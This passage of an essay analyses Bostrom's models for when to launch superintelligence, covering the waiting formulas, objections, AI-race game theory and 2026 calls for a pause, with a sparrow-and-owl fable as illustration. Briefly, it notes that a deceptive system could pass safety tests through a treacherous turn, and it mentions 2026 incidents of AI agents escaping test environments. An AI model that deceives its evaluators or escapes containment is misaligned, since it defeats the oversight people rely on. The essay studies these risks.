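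He limits the question in two ways. He counts only people who already exist, and he leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or the possibility that people live in a simulation. He then begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore lengthens the average life if

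(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately. This holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years on average, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent, which is still an enormous risk.

Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger by a fixed fraction each year. Their expected remaining years, if they launch at time t, are

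E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀exp(−rt))/m₁

The first part counts the years they live before the launch. The second counts the years afterwards, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it goes well. Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best time to launch is

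t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this comes out negative. The formula gives the following waits.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and when it improves very quickly, people don't need to wait long. The formula implies that people should launch as soon as the risk falls to a level that doesn't depend on the initial risk. That level is about 19 percent with progress of 10 percent a year, and about 69 percent with progress of 1 percent a year.

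Bostrom adds several refinements, some of which favor waiting longer and others launching sooner. If people care less about the distant future, the extra centuries are worth less to them, so they should wait longer. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about two years and eight months. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. Most people also value the next few decades more than a tenth or eleventh century. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and this reluctance favors a longer wait.

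The most important refinement divides the wait into the time before AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability) exists and the time between its creation and release. Researchers can study only weaker forerunners in the first period, but in the second they can examine the real system and get its help with the work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, with very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year and slower progress after that. The best plan is often to hurry to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would otherwise take five years, this can mean launching after only 1.3 years.

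In another version of the model, people test the system during the pause. Its chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails 90 percent of the time. Bostrom starts from seven equally likely levels of danger, which average 50 percent. Under his rule, a single pass would lower the average to about 20 percent. But an owl capable of a treacherous turn would pass the tests, and a flock following the rule would then release it sooner.

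The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch. In the fable, old and young sparrows would disagree about when to fetch the owl.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the paper, he writes that it becomes "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version on the forum LessWrong, also called *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he writes "plausible" instead. He also advises readers there not to fixate on the numbers. He says he had planned to analyze the impersonal view too, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

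### Objections to the 2026 paper

One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the choice between superintelligence and no further progress "a terribly false dichotomy". The commenter argued that people could get ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without building a fully general and autonomous machine, and that each gain in wisdom would make them less likely to gamble badly later. Another commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence.

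Bostrom considers that possibility, writing that an effective treatment for aging could push the best launch date back considerably. He told commenters that such medicine would be a good way to gain time, though progress so far had been slow. But his main results assume no such treatment. If people could expect to live 80 more years instead of 40, the eight-month wait in the table would become about six and a half years. The objection is therefore a strong one against the hurry in the basic model. In the fable's terms, a flock that learned to build sturdier nests and post a lookout for the cat would have more time for taming.

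In another commenter's calculation, a modest concern for future generations removes most of the urgency. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and they can still expect to live about 1,000 more. The risk of catastrophe would fall to about 6 percent over those 11 years, compared with 19 percent if people waited only as long as was best for themselves. The same commenter found that the paper gave a wait of 14.3 years in one extreme case where it should have been about 31.4, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.

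In the basic model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, because both leave existing people with the same number of expected years. The difference matters to anyone who cares what happens afterwards, since the survivors of the second plan could have children. Bostrom replied that he did not mean a 97 percent risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level.

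The Swedish mathematician Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper came as "a bit of a shock" to people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström thinks Bostrom can use the person-affecting assumption to disown the reckless conclusion whenever someone challenges it, and holds him responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence.

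In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out separately. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the point about consent. A heart patient decides about his own operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Pastus at least had the enthusiastic support of the flock, except for Scronkfinkle and perhaps one or two others. Bostrom says that one can analyze what is in people's interests without settling who should choose.

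### How long the sparrows should wait

A simpler example separates the cost of waiting from Bostrom's assumptions about medicine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the flock could have an owl at any time, and its chance of success after t years of taming is

s(t) = 1 − 0.5exp(−0.1t)

so it starts at 50 percent and rises toward 100. A fraction m of the sparrows dies each year. If nothing matters except living to see a tame owl, the flock should make s(t)exp(−mt) as large as possible, which happens when

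s′/s = m

The flock should stop waiting when the percentage increase in the chance of success from another year of taming falls to the percentage of sparrows who would die that year. According to Bostrom, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) used the same rule to weigh the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of waiting.

| Yearly rate of loss (m) | Best wait | Chance the owl is tame |
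|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 years | 99% |
| 1% | 17 years | 91% |
| 2.5% | 9 years | 80% |
| 5% | 4 years | 67% |
| 10% | None | 50% |

If m is 1 percent, the best wait is about 17 years. But suppose only the survival of the flock matters, because new chicks replace the sparrows that die. Then m is the yearly chance that some other disaster destroys the whole flock. If that is 0.1 percent, the best wait is about 39 years. Even for the same flock, owl and dangers, the best wait can depend on what the sparrows care about.

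If individual sparrows still die at 1 percent a year, the longer wait lowers the chance that a bird alive today will live to see a tame owl, from 77 to 67 percent. Real sparrows die at a rate much higher than 10 percent a year, so by the person-affecting rule they should fetch the owl immediately.

The example ignores how good the sparrows' lives are before the owl arrives. A flock that already lives comfortably has more to lose from a bad owl, so it should wait somewhat longer than the table suggests.

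The cost of waiting adds a term to the fable's argument but doesn't overturn it, because an untamed owl is still just as dangerous. In the fable, m is zero, so the flock should go on taming forever because each extra year helps a little. If m is above zero, the flock has to stop at some point and accept the remaining danger.

Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor" is a bigger change because it alters the order of work. The flock should fetch the egg quickly and do much of the taming afterwards, which is closer to Pastus's plan than to Scronkfinkle's. But Pastus would raise the owl before thinking about taming it, while Bostrom would have the flock stop and study the owl before letting it loose.

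That plan requires the owl to do no harm while the sparrows study it. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, although he allows that the world may become more dangerous while people wait. The assumption that it can't happen earlier looks like one of the model's weaker ones after the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. If an owl can escape during the pause, the case for the original order is stronger.

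### Other flocks

Waiting is harder still if somebody else might fetch an owl first. The year before the fable appeared, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first AI. Bostrom used the idea again in Box 13 of *Superintelligence*.

Each team has a fixed ability and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI doesn't work safely, everyone suffers a disaster.

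A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

By taking slightly less care, a team becomes more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, each of the n teams settles on

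care = μ/(e × n)

or on full care if this comes to more than 1. Ability varies evenly between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
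| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding more teams to the race increases the danger because each team is less likely to win. The risk a team adds by cutting corners matters only if that team wins, so each team has less reason to be careful, while the advantage of cutting corners stays the same.

Information can increase the danger because teams that know the race is close can respond by taking less care. If every team's ability is public, the leader wins by reducing its care just enough that the runner-up gives up trying to overtake it. With enmity at 1 and an ability gap of 0.1, the leader's care is also 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

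The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Scronkfinkle can at best persuade his own flock. Suppose his flock is one of five in the first row of the table with e = 1, where each flock's care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If his flock becomes perfectly careful while the others don't change, its chance of winning falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent, and the chance of disaster falls only to 58 percent. Merging his flock with a neighboring one would help more, since a race among four flocks has a 50 percent chance of disaster. If all five agreed to take full care, the chance of disaster would be zero.

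He could also share whatever he learned about taming with the other flocks. This would often help, but Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Selfish actors who value their own survival will accept larger gambles than are good for humanity. A flock too frightened to fetch an owl might go ahead once it had a taming method that worked fairly well.

The racing model is very simple. It assumes that one team wins everything, no team can drop out, and a team can always go faster by taking less care. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how great the danger is. A flock led by Pastus would underestimate the danger and might take even less care than the model predicts.

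### Calls for a slower search in 2026

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. It might move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or become a permanent ban. He is more favorable to a pause by a single leading company that uses its lead for safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says nobody can tell which company is ahead, and any lead is a few months.

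In July 2026 a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two". Earlier that year, Häggström had criticized both Amodei and Bostrom for wanting to push ahead, quoting "We have no time to lose" from the end of one of Amodei's essays.

Amodei's request is close to Bostrom's advice, although Bostrom would prefer to spend the extra time after AGI exists. It also looks worthwhile in the example of the waiting sparrows, even for a flock that cares only about its living members. Two years of taming at the start raise the chance of success from 50 to 59 percent, while about 2 percent of the birds die.

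But a year or two is longer than the lead Bostrom thinks any company has. A rival would probably overtake a company that waited that long alone, so the companies would have to slow down together. For this reason, Amodei asked for coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

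A government could require every company under its authority to take the same precautions at the same time. Scronkfinkle could not do this with the neighboring flocks. The government would still have to deal with companies abroad. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were in a close race, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle.

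In late September, US President Donald Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.
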